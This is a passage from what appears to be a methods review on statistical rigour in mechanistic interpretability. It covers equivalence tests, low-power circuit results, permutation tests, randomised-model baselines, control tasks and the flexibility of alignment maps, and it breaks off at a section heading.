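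Testing edges one at a time has limits that more data cannot remove. If two edges carry the same information, removing either one changes little, so both look unnecessary, but removing both would break the circuit. Conversely, if one edge raises the score by 1 and another lowers it by 1, removing either changes the score, so both look necessary, but removing both would leave the score unchanged. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) distinguishes several meanings of "minimal" for this reason. A quasi-minimal circuit has at least one indispensable component, a locally minimal circuit has only indispensable components, and a cardinally minimal circuit is the smallest faithful circuit.

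Shi and colleagues' test is a statistical version of local minimality. Showing that a candidate contains no smaller faithful circuit requires testing combinations of edges, which is possible only for very small circuits. *Circuit Condensation*, which trains models further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges, ruled out smaller faithful circuits in 19 cases by testing 5,952 combinations. The edges had a median of 7.4 interaction partners each, so their individual effects would have poorly predicted their joint effect.

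### When a circuit passes because the data are few

The main weakness of the independence and equivalence tests is that a small dataset makes a circuit more likely to pass. A test may fail to reject its null hypothesis because the null is roughly true or because there is too little data to show that it is false. The second explanation is more likely when the test has low power, meaning a low probability of detecting a real departure from the null.

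An ordinary correlation test shows how using less data can make an incomplete circuit more likely to pass. Suppose the remainder's score has a true correlation of 0.2 with the full model's. With 50 inputs, a test at the 0.05 level detects this correlation about 28 percent of the time, so a circuit that leaves this much behind passes nearly three times out of four. With 500 inputs, the test detects it more than 99 percent of the time, and the same circuit almost always fails.

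The equivalence test behaves the same way. A circuit that beats the model on 5 of 20 prompts passes with a p-value of 0.13, but one that beats it on 25 of 100, the same rate, fails with a p-value of 0.001.

This casts doubt on the best result in the paper. The induction circuit is the only one from a trained model that passed the independence test, and its dataset had only 40 sequences of 300 tokens. If each sequence supplied one pair of scores, a correlation test would detect a true correlation of 0.2 only 23 percent of the time, and the true correlation would have to be about 0.43 for the test to detect it 80 percent of the time. HSIC has different power, but Rindt and colleagues guarantee that its permutation test detects any dependence only as the number of data points grows without limit. The HSIC estimate for induction was also 0.001 to three decimals, the same as for IOI and docstring,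 although estimates from different tasks are not strictly comparable. Shi and colleagues acknowledge that they did not study how often their tests miss a real departure. The induction circuit may well be the best of the four, but a p-value of 0.669 is not evidence that removing it removes everything the model uses for the task.

The minimality test is less exposed to this problem because researchers can generate as many random edges as they like. But more random edges do not make up for too few prompts, since the measured effect of each edge is an average over prompts.

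A paper that reports a null result can state how large an effect it could have missed, as Bayat Makou and colleagues do in their study of circuits for copying a sequence of tokens. They found separate circuits for rare and common tokens, then tested whether the edges specific to one group helped that group more than the others. They report that this test has 80 percent power only for an advantage of at least 1.3 to 2.6 percentage points of accuracy, depending on the model. They also ran their whole analysis on small transformers trained to use two different mechanisms, and it detected the difference. This makes their null result much more convincing, because it shows that the analysis can detect a known difference.

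### Testing for a small difference instead

The remedy is to reverse the hypotheses, so that the researcher has to produce evidence of similarity. *Kernel Tests of Equivalence* (Liu and Gandy, 2026) describes the general form of this approach, called equivalence testing. The null hypothesis is that the difference is at least as large as a margin θ, and rejecting it shows that the difference is smaller. Drug regulators use such tests to decide whether a generic drug works like the original. Despite its name, Shi and colleagues' equivalence test does not reverse the hypotheses, because its null hypothesis is that the circuit and the model are equally good.

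The simplest version uses two one-sided tests. Suppose the quantity tested is the correlation between the remainder's score and the full model's, with a margin of 0.2. One test must rule out a true correlation of 0.2 or more, and the other must rule out a true correlation of −0.2 or less. Running both at the 0.05 level is equivalent to checking whether the 90 percent confidence interval lies entirely between −0.2 and 0.2.

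| Inputs | Measured correlation | p-value, null of no correlation | 90% interval | Shown to be within ±0.2? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.02 | 0.89 | −0.22 to 0.25 | No |
| 500 | 0.02 | 0.66 | −0.05 to 0.09 | Yes |
| 5,000 | 0.05 | 0.0004 | 0.03 to 0.07 | Yes |

Under the old rule, the circuit in the top row passes and the one in the bottom row fails. The reversed test correctly fails the top circuit, because with 50 inputs the correlation could still be as high as 0.25. It passes the bottom one, because with 5,000 inputs the correlation is certainly both nonzero and small. Even if the true correlation is zero, the researcher needs about 210 inputs for an 80 percent chance of passing the reversed test.

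The same reversal works for the comparison between circuit and model. With a permitted winning rate of 40 to 60 percent, a circuit that wins exactly half the time needs about 70 prompts to pass. Testing the size of the gap is better still. Suppose the absolute gap between the circuit's and the model's logit difference averages 0.30 over 100 independent prompts, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The standard error is 0.05, so the upper limit for the true average gap is 0.30 + 1.645 × 0.05, or about 0.38. The circuit would pass with a margin of 0.5 but not with 0.35. One test is enough because an absolute gap cannot be negative.

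The margin needs a justification, or it becomes another arbitrary round number. *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers* (2026) compared two kinds of probe, small models trained to read information from activations, in ten language models. It set the margin for the difference between them at 0.03, twice the tolerance of 0.015 it had measured across layers. In circuit work, one could remove all of the circuit except a single head known to matter and measure how much dependence remains. With a margin below that amount, the test could detect that a circuit was missing such a head. Liu and Gandy suggest deriving the margin from the data, as the smallest difference that the test could detect with a chosen power. This keeps the test from having too little power to be useful, but it also gives a small study a wide margin, which brings back part of the original problem.

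Researchers can also avoid choosing a margin by reporting the smallest one the data support. *Open-Weight Masked Introspection* (2026) takes this approach because, with more than 11,000 paired trials, an ordinary test would detect effects far too small to matter. In the table above, the smallest supported margins are 0.25, 0.09 and 0.07. A reader who thinks 0.2 is too lenient can then apply a stricter standard.

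These calculations again assume independent data points. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) could detect effects of at least 0.335 standard deviations with 195 test items, and concluded that any effect was smaller than 0.4. It notes that the items came from only 75 prompts, so the smallest detectable effect is materially larger when the prompt is the unit of analysis. If items from the same prompt were completely redundant, that threshold would be 0.54, and the conclusion would no longer hold.

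Reversing the independence test itself is harder because shuffling produces data with no dependence, while the reversed null hypothesis requires a dependence of at least the margin. Dette and Kroll (2024), in *Detecting practically significant dependencies in infinite dimensional data via distance correlations*, explain why standard permutation tests do not easily fit such hypotheses. Their test can show that distance correlation, which runs from 0 to 1 and is closely related to HSIC, exceeds a threshold. To show that dependence falls below a threshold, a researcher needs a test such as the one for approximate independence in *Testing semiparametric model-equivalence hypotheses based on the characteristic function* (2021). An interval for the ordinary correlation is an easier substitute, but it covers only linear dependence.

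### Shuffled labels in recent circuit studies

Most permutation tests in circuit papers from 2026 are conventional, in that the researcher hopes to reject the null hypothesis. They differ in what they shuffle, which determines what a small p-value means.

Shuffling the input labels tests whether a search has found structure in noise. Li, Khargonekar and Shen (2026), in *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers*, gave Pythia-410M prompts with 200 symbols, either 50 or 150 of them the letter B and the rest C. They measured how the number of Bs changed the model's preference between two answer words, and searched for up to 12 attention heads that carry this effect. Because such a search always returns some heads, they repeated the whole search in 99 trials, each time randomly swapping the "50" and "150" labels within matched pairs of prompts. No trial scored as high as the search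 with the real labels, so the p-value was 0.01, the lowest possible with 99 trials.

Li and colleagues could run this test for only one of the four ways they ordered the symbols. They required at least eight distinct pairs, which give 256 ways to assign the labels. The other three orderings give the same prompt every time for a given count, so there is only one distinct pair and two ways to assign the labels, however often the prompts are repeated.

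This test shows that the model responds to the count and that the chosen heads carry some of the response, but not that they carry more than other heads would. The score can never exceed the size of the count's effect on the output, and random label swaps make that effect average out to nearly nothing. The shuffled trials therefore had little chance of a high score, whichever heads the search picked. In a separate comparison on the same ordering, removing the selected heads reduced the effect by 87 percent, while removing layer-matched random heads reduced it by 7 percent, which is evidence that the selected heads do carry more. Li and colleagues note that rejecting the null hypothesis does not prove that the mechanism is unique.

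If a candidate was found by search, every trial must still repeat the search. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2026) applies the same rule to studies that compare two models layer by layer and report the most similar pair of layers. Such studies must also select the most similar pair in each shuffled trial.

Other studies shuffle the heads instead of the inputs, to test whether two tasks or two models use the same heads. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) compared the heads most important for sycophancy (agreeing with a user who is wrong) with those most important for lying. In Gemma-2-2B, 13 of the top 15 heads were the same, compared with about one expected by chance. The study shuffled heads only within their layer, and the overlap was still significant in all eight models tested (p < 0.0001). Like other layer-matched comparisons, this test does not show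 that the shared heads are specific to sycophancy and lying.

A p-value can also be tiny because the null hypothesis was implausible from the start. *Rewired or Gated?* (2026) compared the top heads and edges of language models before and after instruction tuning, the further training that teaches a model to follow instructions. Its null hypothesis was that the two sets are independent random draws, so an exact formula gives the p-value without shuffling. The p-values were at most 7 × 10⁻¹⁵ for heads and 3 × 10⁻⁹³ for edges. But instruction tuning starts from the original model's weights, so some overlap was almost certain, and the informative result is the size of the overlap.

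What the researcher shuffles matters as much in these comparisons as it does with templates. *Modular Cognitive Architecture Emerges in Large Language Models* (2026) tested whether circuits for tasks in the same cognitive domain overlap more than circuits for tasks in different domains. It shuffled the tasks' domain labels 10,000 times and recomputed all the averages each time. Shuffling the overlaps between pairs of tasks would have been wrong, because all overlaps involving the same task depend on that task's circuit.

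Shuffling can also account for choices made during the analysis, if the researcher lists them. *Borrowed Geometry* (2026) found that four heads in Gemma 4 31B whose removal did the most damage also ranked among the top 38 of 192 heads at copying text. The probability of this by chance is 0.0013. But the analysis could also have used one of two other abilities instead of copying, or a cutoff of 30 or 50 instead of 38. When the study used the best of these options for each shuffled trial, the p-value rose to 0.013. The four heads were also chosen from five that met the damage criterion, and the fifth ranked 114th at copying. With all five included and the original cutoff, the probability that at least four would rank in the top 38 by chance is 0.006.

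## Rerunning the analysis on randomised models

Shuffling labels breaks the link between inputs and answers but leaves the trained model unchanged. A researcher can also keep the data and randomise the model's weights. If the discovery method then finds an explanation that fits as well as the one for the trained model, training contributed little to the score.

1. Replace some or all of the model's weights with random ones.
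2. Run the whole discovery method on the randomised model, with the same prompts, settings and circuit size.
3. Score the explanation that the method returns.
4. Repeat with fresh random weights, for example 100 times.
5. Compare the trained model's score with the 100 null scores, using the Monte Carlo p-value.

Because the trained model's circuit was found by search, each random model needs its own search too. Scoring the trained model's circuit, edge for edge, in each random model would take less compute, but the test would be far too easy to pass. With gradient attribution, searching 100 models takes about 300 passes per prompt, while methods that train a mask or an alignment map need 100 training runs.

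The idea became popular through work on saliency maps, which highlight the pixels that supposedly mattered most to an image classifier's decision. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues randomised a trained classifier in 17 stages, from the output layer down to the input, and recomputed the maps at each stage. Maps from plain gradients and GradCAM changed, as they should, but maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM did not, so those maps could not have been showing what the classifier had learned. They looked much like the output of an edge detector, which involves no model.

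For some methods, the result depended on how the team measured similarity. With integrated gradients, the outline of a bird remained visible after several stages of randomisation, and the sizes of the pixel scores still correlated with the original ones. But when the team included the sign of each score, which shows whether the pixel counted for or against the prediction, the correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were random.

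Adebayo and colleagues also trained classifiers on randomly permuted labels until they had memorised more than 95 percent of them. Such a network has learned to fit its training data but has learned nothing about how images relate to their true labels, so it is a stricter null case than a network with random weights. However, each one requires its own training run.

### What to randomise

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* lists several ways to randomise a model.

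| What the researcher replaces | What survives | Question |
|---|---|---|
| All weights | The architecture, and a distinct vector for each token | Does the score require any training? |
| All weights except the embeddings | What training stored about individual tokens | Do the trained layers add anything? |
| One block (a layer's heads and MLP) | Everything the other layers learned | Does the explanation depend on this layer? |
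| The directions of the activations, by a random rotation | All distances and angles between activations | Does it matter which directions carry the information? |
| The final weights, by an earlier checkpoint's | Whatever the model had learned by then | Did the mechanism appear along with the behaviour? |

The scale of the random weights can affect the result. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025), Heap, Lawson and colleagues drew new weights with the same mean and variance as each trained matrix. They also used the Pythia models' published initial weights, from before the first training step. The matched weights gave results closer to the trained model's, probably because training changes the size of the weights. Researchers who compare a trained model only with its initial weights could therefore mistake a difference in scale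 for a difference in learning.

Rotation is a poor null for linear probes because a probe that can use any direction will find the rotated one, and with the usual penalties on large weights it will score exactly the same. Rotation is useful for testing claims about individual neurons. It can break the connection to later layers if the researcher rotates the activations without adjusting the weights applied to them.

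Reinitialising one block is a useful test when a circuit supposedly depends on particular layers. If the IOI circuit relies on name mover heads in one layer, a search should find a much worse circuit after that layer is reinitialised. However, the block's random output also disrupts every later layer. Reinitialising a nearby block that the circuit hardly uses shows how much of the damage comes from this general disruption.

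Checkpoints from a single training run are useful for plotting the circuit's score and the model's ability against training time, to check whether the two rise together. They cannot supply the 100 null cases for a p-value, because they are not independent draws and neighbouring checkpoints are nearly identical.

### Scoring a circuit in a model that cannot do the task

Randomising the model causes a problem for circuits that doesn't arise with probes. Normalised faithfulness divides by the difference between the full model's metric and the fully ablated model's, and this difference is close to zero in a random model.

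In the earlier example, the trained model's effect was 3.0 and its circuit scored 80 percent. Suppose that in one randomised model the full model's logit difference is 0.02, the ablated model's is −0.01 and the circuit's is 0.05. The circuit's faithfulness is then 0.06/0.03, or 200 percent. In a second randomised model, the corresponding values are 0.01, 0.02 and 0.05, so the faithfulness is 0.03/−0.01, or minus 300 percent, though neither circuit does anything useful.

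A reference distribution made of such numbers is useless. Suppose the numerator and denominator follow independent normal distributions centred on zero, with similar spreads. Then about 29 percent of random models will score 80 percent or more, and a candidate will need a faithfulness of about 630 percent to reach a p-value of 0.05, so even a perfect circuit, which scores 100 percent, would fail.

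Measuring the gap between a circuit and its own full model without the division is even more misleading. The gap is 0.6 in the trained model and 0.03 in the first random model. The random circuit looks 20 times more faithful because nothing in a random model changes the output much.

Heap and colleagues had the same problem with a different score. The score compares the rise in loss from replacing a layer's activations with reconstructions to the rise from replacing them with zeros. They plotted it for every model but warn that it makes sense only for the trained one, because a random model's loss is very poor with or without the replacement.

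The remedy is a score whose scale does not depend on the randomised model. There are at least three:

- Task accuracy, which has a known chance level, such as 50 percent for choosing between two names.
- The circuit's effect divided by the trained model's effect. The first random circuit above would score 0.06/3.0, or 2 percent.
- The divergence between the circuit's output and the trained model's output on the same prompts.

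Accuracy measures whether the circuit can do the task, while divergence measures whether it behaves like the trained model, including where that model is wrong. On IOI the two measures should mostly give similar results, because GPT-2 small almost always gives the right name a higher probability than the wrong one.

A random model will usually do badly on any of these scores, so a candidate that works at all will usually beat all 100 null cases. The comparison is informative mainly when the search is flexible enough to make a random network perform well.

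### Working subnetworks inside random networks

Some searches are flexible enough to find a subset of weights that performs a task even in a random network. An untrained network classifies handwritten digits correctly about 10 percent of the time, which is chance, and switching off a random subset of its weights does not help. But in *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) found that switching off a well-chosen subset raised accuracy far above chance, with the remaining weights unchanged. They then trained the choice of subset directly and reached 65.4 percent accuracy on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories.

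Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) took this much further in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* Their algorithm scores every weight and keeps the highest-scoring ones in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts the scores, while the weights stay at their random values. On ImageNet, a standard set of photographs in a thousand categories, they found a subnetwork of a random network that classified 73.3 percent of images correctly. A normally trained ResNet-34, which is smaller than the full random network, reaches the same accuracy with slightly more weights than the subnetwork (21.8 million compared with 20.6 million).

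Their explanation is combinatorial. Let q be the probability that a given subnetwork happens to be close enough to a good trained network, and let S be the number of subnetworks. The chance that none is good enough is roughly (1 − q)^S. Although q is tiny, S grows so fast with the width of the network that this chance approaches zero. Two of their results fit this argument. Accuracy was highest when the subnetwork kept between 30 and 70 percent of the weights, where the number of possible subnetworks is largest. Accuracy also rose with width when the number of weights kept was fixed.

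Transformers behave in much the same way. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) used one random layer repeatedly and trained a different mask for each use, with the task of translating German to English. They measured translation quality by BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference translation.

| Model | BLEU |
|---|---|
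| Trained normally | 34.7 |
| Random weights, trained masks | 29.5 |
| The same, with pretrained embeddings | 31.0 |
| The same, with pretrained embeddings and twice the width | 34.1 |

A researcher who treated the last of these as a circuit would report that it recovers 98 percent of a trained model's performance, even though it came from a layer that was never trained.

Other circuit searches may not be able to do the same, because most of them choose among edges between whole components, while these masks choose among individual weights. Picking 1,000 of GPT-2 small's 32,491 edges allows about as many outcomes as 6,400 free yes-or-no choices. Picking 20.6 million of the 69 million weights in the ImageNet experiment allows about as many as 61 million such choices. An edge search therefore has far less room to build a working solution in a random GPT-2 small, so a high score from an edge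 search is better evidence than a high score from a mask over weights. The more freely a method can choose, the more it needs a randomised model as a check, especially if it uses trained alignment maps, some of which reach a high IIA in random networks.

### Circuit searches on reset networks

The best-known check of this kind on circuit searches is in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability* (Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues, 2023). The paper compares its own algorithm, ACDC, with two older methods, subnetwork probing and HISP, on the induction task. ACDC prunes edges one at a time, working backwards from the output. Subnetwork probing trains a mask over components, and HISP ranks components by gradient-based importance.

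To test whether these methods would also find circuits that do not exist, they made a "reset network" by shuffling the weights inside each layer's attention matrices and the bias terms of each MLP. This destroys the network's function but preserves many statistics of its activations, such as their average size in each layer. They then ran all three searches on the reset network and scored the resulting circuits by their KL divergence from the original trained network, which avoids dividing by the reset network's own effect.

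All three methods achieved a much lower divergence on the trained network than on the reset one, so their results depend on what the model has learned. But with zero ablation, HISP and subnetwork probing also reduced the divergence on the reset network, and subnetwork probing reduced it to some extent with corrupted activations too. Conmy and colleagues take this as a sign that these two methods are somewhat more prone to finding circuits that aren't there.

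Part of this may have a less worrying explanation. A reset network that confidently predicts the wrong token diverges more from the trained network than one that spreads its probability over many tokens. Switching off components could therefore lower the divergence by spreading out the predictions, without producing any induction. Reporting accuracy alongside divergence would distinguish this effect from induction.

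The clearest numbers come from an earlier study, *Low-Complexity Probing via Finding Subnetworks*. Cao, Sanh and Rush (2021) searched BERT, a 2018 language model, for subnetworks that perform three linguistic tasks: labelling parts of speech, parsing (working out which words depend on which), and finding names of people, places and organisations. They trained a mask over neurons together with a small classifier on top. They then repeated the search on a model with random layers and trained embeddings, and on a fully random model. The scores are out of 100.

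| Task | Trained model | Random layers, trained embeddings | Everything random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 93.4 | 87.5 | 71.5 |
| Parsing | 86.9 | 54.3 | 39.8 |
| Names | 87.9 | 68.1 | 30.8 |

The part-of-speech score of 93.4 is the highest in the table but the weakest evidence about BERT's layers, because the trained layers add only 6 points to what the same search achieves with random layers. For parsing, they add 33. This difference makes sense because a word's part of speech depends mostly on the word itself, while parsing depends on how words relate to each other. Keeping the trained embeddings closes 73 percent of the gap between the fully random and the trained model for parts of speech, but only 31 percent for parsing. With a fixed cutoff of 90, only the part-of-speech result would pass.

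The random baseline also depends on the method. When Cao and colleagues trained all the weights of the fully random model instead of training a mask, it scored 84.4 on part-of-speech tagging and 74.5 on parsing. A method with that much freedom learns the task itself, so its score is weak evidence of what the model already contained.

The study also compared where the subnetworks lay. In the trained model, the remaining weights were concentrated in certain layers, which were lowest for parts of speech, higher for parsing and highest for names. With random layers, they were spread evenly. This comparison directly tests a claim about location and does not require the random model to do the task well. However, the study gives only one figure per condition, so it does not show how much the results vary between random models.

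### Probes that beat guessing but not random networks

These circuit studies lack a reference distribution. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* provides one, made up of 100 randomised models, in each of three experiments. All three experiments use linear probes and none involves a circuit or an ablation, so they do not show how often circuit searches succeed in random models.

In the first experiment, the probes predicted whether each of 1,000 sentences from film reviews was positive or negative, using BERT's activations averaged over the sentence. The probe did much better than guessing at every layer of the trained model, but it was not significantly better at any layer than the same probe on the 100 random models. At the usual 0.05 level, this means at least five of the 100 random models matched the trained one at each layer.

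The probes on random models really do predict sentiment, so a correction for multiple tests would not have caught this. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so averaging the vectors over a sentence gives a compressed list of its words. The probe can then learn that "excellent" goes with good reviews. The trained model's advantage grew in the later layers, however.

In the second experiment, which used parts of speech and 500 sentences, the trained model was significantly better than the random ones only in the middle layers. A Bonferroni correction over BERT's 12 layers would require at least 239 random models, so it is best to read each layer's result separately.

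In the third experiment, probes predicted the latitude and longitude of places from Pythia-160m's activations on their names. The null models had random layers but kept the trained embeddings. The embeddings alone gave an R² of about 0.45, meaning that the probe explained 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced this to about 0.38 by the last layer, while the trained layers raised it slightly. By the final layers, the trained model was about 25 standard deviations above the random ones. This separates them very clearly, although the difference in R² is modest. Someone who compared the trained model only with guessing would credit the layers with accuracy that came mostly from the embeddings.

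### Sparse autoencoders on random transformers

Many recent circuits are built from features instead of heads and MLP layers. The features usually come from a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of a few items from a large dictionary. Researchers hope that each item, or latent, stands for one concept. To check this at scale, they have a language model describe the text on which a latent is active, then test how well a model can use the description to identify the tokens that activate the latent.

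Heap and colleagues trained such autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and on randomised versions of the same models. For the largest model, the description scores for the trained and randomised versions overlapped. When they replaced each token's embedding with random numbers, drawn afresh every time the token occurred, the score fell to near chance. The scores therefore seem to depend on each token having a consistent vector, which a random network provides, and hardly at all on training.

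The trained and random models did differ in the kind of features they had. The team measured how many different tokens each latent responds to. In the trained model, this number grew from layer to layer, as one would expect if later layers represent more abstract concepts. In the random models it stayed low, and many latents responded to only one or a few tokens. A latent that is active only on the word "Tuesday" is easy to describe and scores well, but we learn nothing from it about what the model computes.

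Some results are more favourable to the method. In the same study, the gap between trained and random versions was clearer for the smallest models. Heap and colleagues also cite earlier work where description scores separated trained from random one-layer transformers, and where autoencoders found much more structure in trained chess models than in random ones. They suggest that language is a special case because individual words are both rare and meaningful, while a useful chess concept such as a fork need not be rare. They claim only that average scores do not show autoencoders finding anything beyond what is in a random model, not that autoencoders find nothing more.

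A follow-up, *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026), randomises parts of the autoencoder instead of the model. It uses a trained language model's activations to compare ordinary autoencoders with three versions in which some components stay frozen at random values. One version was prompted by the observation that an autoencoder's loss stops improving early, while its dictionary is still close to its random starting point. The paper compares the autoencoders on four common measures: how well they reconstruct activations, how easy their latents are to describe, how well the latents predict known concepts, and how well the latents work for editing the model's behaviour.

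Random models test whether the language model's training affects the score, while frozen autoencoders test whether the autoencoder's training does. For circuits, using frozen autoencoders corresponds to drawing random circuits from the trained model.

### Structure that a random network passes on

The main objection to using randomised models as a null is that they still do useful computation. A random transformer keeps tokens distinct, mixes information between positions and passes it to the output. Adebayo and colleagues point out that random image networks have long served as reasonable starting points for classification and can remove noise from pictures. An explanation that scores no better on the trained model than on a random one may therefore accurately describe something that both models do. Heap and colleagues similarly note that autoencoders might be faithfully describing the simple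 computation that a random network performs.

The objection is correct, and it limits what we can conclude when a result fails this test. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* warns against concluding that BERT's early and late layers lack information about parts of speech, since much of that information is already in the embeddings and survives random layers. Comparing the trained model with a randomised one measures what training added. If the claim is only that a layer contains certain information, the probe just has to beat guessing, which it has already done.

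Most circuit explanations are stronger claims than that, because they are about how the trained model produces a behaviour. But a trained model can also rely on structure it did not have to learn. Suppose a search finds a circuit with 87 percent accuracy in a trained model, and circuits with 85 percent accuracy in models that keep the trained embeddings but have random layers. Training the layers then accounts for very little of the score. If ablating the circuit in the trained model reduces accuracy to chance, the model still depends on it. A researcher who reported only the comparison with random layers might wrongly dismiss the circuit, while reporting only the ablation might lead them to credit the layers with a computation that the embeddings had made almost unnecessary.

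## Meaningless tasks and flexible mappings

Randomising a model removes the mechanism and keeps the task, whereas a control task keeps the trained model but replaces the correct answers with arbitrary ones, which the model has no mechanism for producing. If a method still scores highly on the control task, the method itself has supplied most of the behaviour attributed to the model.

### Control tasks and selectivity

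Hewitt and Liang introduced control tasks in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (2019). In part-of-speech tagging, a probe labels "cat" as a noun and "ran" as a verb. For the control task, the researcher gives each word in the vocabulary a random label and keeps it the same in every sentence, so "cat" might always be label 7 and "ran" always label 31. The language model never learned these labels, so a probe that gets them right in new sentences must have memorised them during its own training.

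Hewitt and Liang measure how much better the probe does on the real task:

$$\text{selectivity} = \text{accuracy on the real task} - \text{accuracy on the control task}$$

Suppose a probe with a large hidden layer scores 97 percent on real labels and 92 percent on random ones, while a simpler probe scores 96 and 70 percent. Their selectivities are 5 and 26 points. If we treat the control score as the null and 100 percent as the ceiling, the probes achieve 63 and 87 percent of the possible gain over the null. The simpler probe is slightly less accurate but gives much better evidence about the model.

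Hewitt and Liang found that popular probes on ELMo, a 2018 language model, were not selective. Probes on ELMo's first layer tagged parts of speech slightly more accurately than probes on its second, but probes on the second were considerably more selective. This doesn't settle which layer represents parts of speech better, because a probe can memorise a table of words only if the layer still distinguishes the words. Probes on a layer that has lost some of this information will be more selective for that reason alone.

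*CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024), a benchmark of methods for finding linguistic features in language models, applies the idea to interventions. Unlike a probe, which only reads activations, an alignment map also has to change the model's output. If the feature is whether the subject is singular or plural, swapping it should turn "is" into "are". The control task keeps the same two groups of sentences but assigns them unrelated words, so the swap might have to turn "dog" into "give". The score is based on how far the swap shifts the odds towards the new word, and selectivity is again the difference between the real and control scores. Because the distinction between the inputs is real and only its link to the output is arbitrary, the control tests whether the method could have connected a real feature to any output the researcher chose.

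### A small circuit for a nonsense task

Circuit searches can also succeed on meaningless tasks. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, OpenAI researchers trained transformers with mostly zero weights, then trained masks to prune them to a few nodes per task. A later replication confirmed that these models usually have smaller circuits than ordinary transformers at the same loss, and that the circuits look understandable. It also added a control task.

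In the real task, a sentence that begins "when Rita" and describes an action should continue with "she", and one about Leo with "he". There were ten names. In the control task, the correct continuation was "is" for male names and "when" for female names. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did the control task with a loss below 0.05, which corresponds to over 95 percent accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss.

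Both circuits would pass a 95 percent accuracy cutoff, so the evidence comes from their sizes. A 10-node pronoun circuit is some evidence of a mechanism because the meaningless task seems to need three times as many nodes, but a 30-node pronoun circuit with the same accuracy would be hardly any evidence. A researcher can compare the tasks properly by plotting accuracy against size for both and measuring the difference in accuracy at the size of the proposed circuit.

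It is less surprising that 30 nodes are enough when the search can choose among so many sets of nodes and only has to match ten names to two answers. Layer normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits, also helps. Pruning shrinks the residual stream, so the rescaling amplifies whatever is left, and a weak push towards the right word can decide the output. When the replication fixed the scale at its value in the full model, the circuits needed many more nodes to reach the same loss.

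Even circuits for real tasks worked differently from the full model. In the full model, one attention head attended strongly to the name. The pruned pronoun circuit had lost the parts that direct this attention, so the head attended equally to every token. The circuit still worked because its remaining nodes were active almost only on names. In another circuit, a node classified sentences as questions after pruning but not before.

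The most useful test ran the pruned circuits on a kind of prompt not used during pruning. In a simplified version of IOI, each prompt mentions two people and should be completed with "him" or "her" to match the first person's gender. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed either by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second's. Only the first method works when both people have the same gender, and the full model must be using something like it, since it gets 81 percent of such prompts right. Of 100 pruning runs with different random starts, 77 produced circuits that reached the target loss on opposite-gender prompts. Many of these circuits used only the second method and gave the correct word a probability near zero on same-gender prompts.

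A faithful circuit should succeed and fail where the model does, even on prompts that the search never used. The pruning data could not distinguish the two methods, but the data were therefore not the only problem. Including same-gender prompts would have removed this shortcut, but researchers cannot design data to exclude a shortcut they don't know about.

These results do not apply directly to OpenAI's circuits, because OpenAI used mean ablation. The replication used zero ablation because it usually gave smaller circuits. Mean ablation needed about 100 nodes for the pronoun task, but it may give more faithful circuits.

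Researchers who work on splitting a network's weights into interpretable parts have proposed a different remedy, which is to ablate a random subset of the nodes outside the circuit each time, or to let an adversary choose the subset that does the most damage. A search that ablates all the outside nodes at once can leave important nodes out of the circuit if the effects of removing them happen to cancel. If the outside nodes don't matter, the circuit should work whichever of them are missing. An unrestricted adversary could break even a correct circuit by exploiting noise in individual prompts, so in this scheme it has to choose one subset for a whole batch.

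### Why any algorithm fits any network

An alignment map can be far more flexible than a mask. It converts a layer's activations into the same number of new coordinates, some of which represent a variable of the algorithm. To swap the variable, the researcher converts the activations for a base input and a source input, copies the variable's coordinates from the source to the base, and converts the result back. In general, the map only has to be invertible.

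Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that this requirement is too weak. If the map can be any invertible function, then for any algorithm and any network there is a map that gives an IIA of 100 percent, provided that five assumptions hold:

1. The possible inputs can be listed one by one, as texts and digital images can.
2. No two inputs produce the same activations in any layer.
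3. In every layer, some activation leads to each possible output.
4. The network is large enough to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one coordinate to spare in each layer.
5. The network solves the task.

The fifth assumption limits "any algorithm" to those that give the same answers as the network on ordinary inputs, but some of these are absurd. For example, an algorithm could add a and b by setting a variable p to 1 if a is even and 0 if it is odd, then outputting a + b + p, minus 1 if a is even. The last two terms cancel, so the sums are always right. But if the base is 17 + 25 and the source is 30 + 47, replacing the base's p with the source's changes the output from 42 to 43. The theorem guarantees a map under which a network that adds correctly also outputs 43 after the corresponding swap.

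The proof builds such a map in two stages. First, it assigns each activation that occurs on an ordinary input a distinct value in every new coordinate, which is possible because there are more real numbers than inputs. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole input, so the coordinate for p determines whether a is even, and the spare coordinate still identifies the original sum.

The second stage deals with the swaps. After the swap, the coordinate for p comes from 30 + 47 and the others come from 17 + 25. No ordinary input produces this combination, so the map can convert it back into any activation not already assigned. The combination identifies both sums and therefore the answer the algorithm predicts, 43, so the map converts it into an activation that makes the network output 43. The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and there are infinitely many of them,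 so each combination can have its own and the map stays invertible.

In effect, the map is a lookup table containing the answer to every possible swap. The network only turns the chosen activation into an output.

The assumptions are fairly realistic. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights satisfies the second one with probability 1, if we ignore rounding. The third can fail in theory, but language models seem able to produce nearly every token in practice. However, the theorem only establishes that the map exists, and finding it may require complete knowledge of the network and all its inputs. Sutter and colleagues call this a form of extreme overfitting.

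### What trained maps achieve

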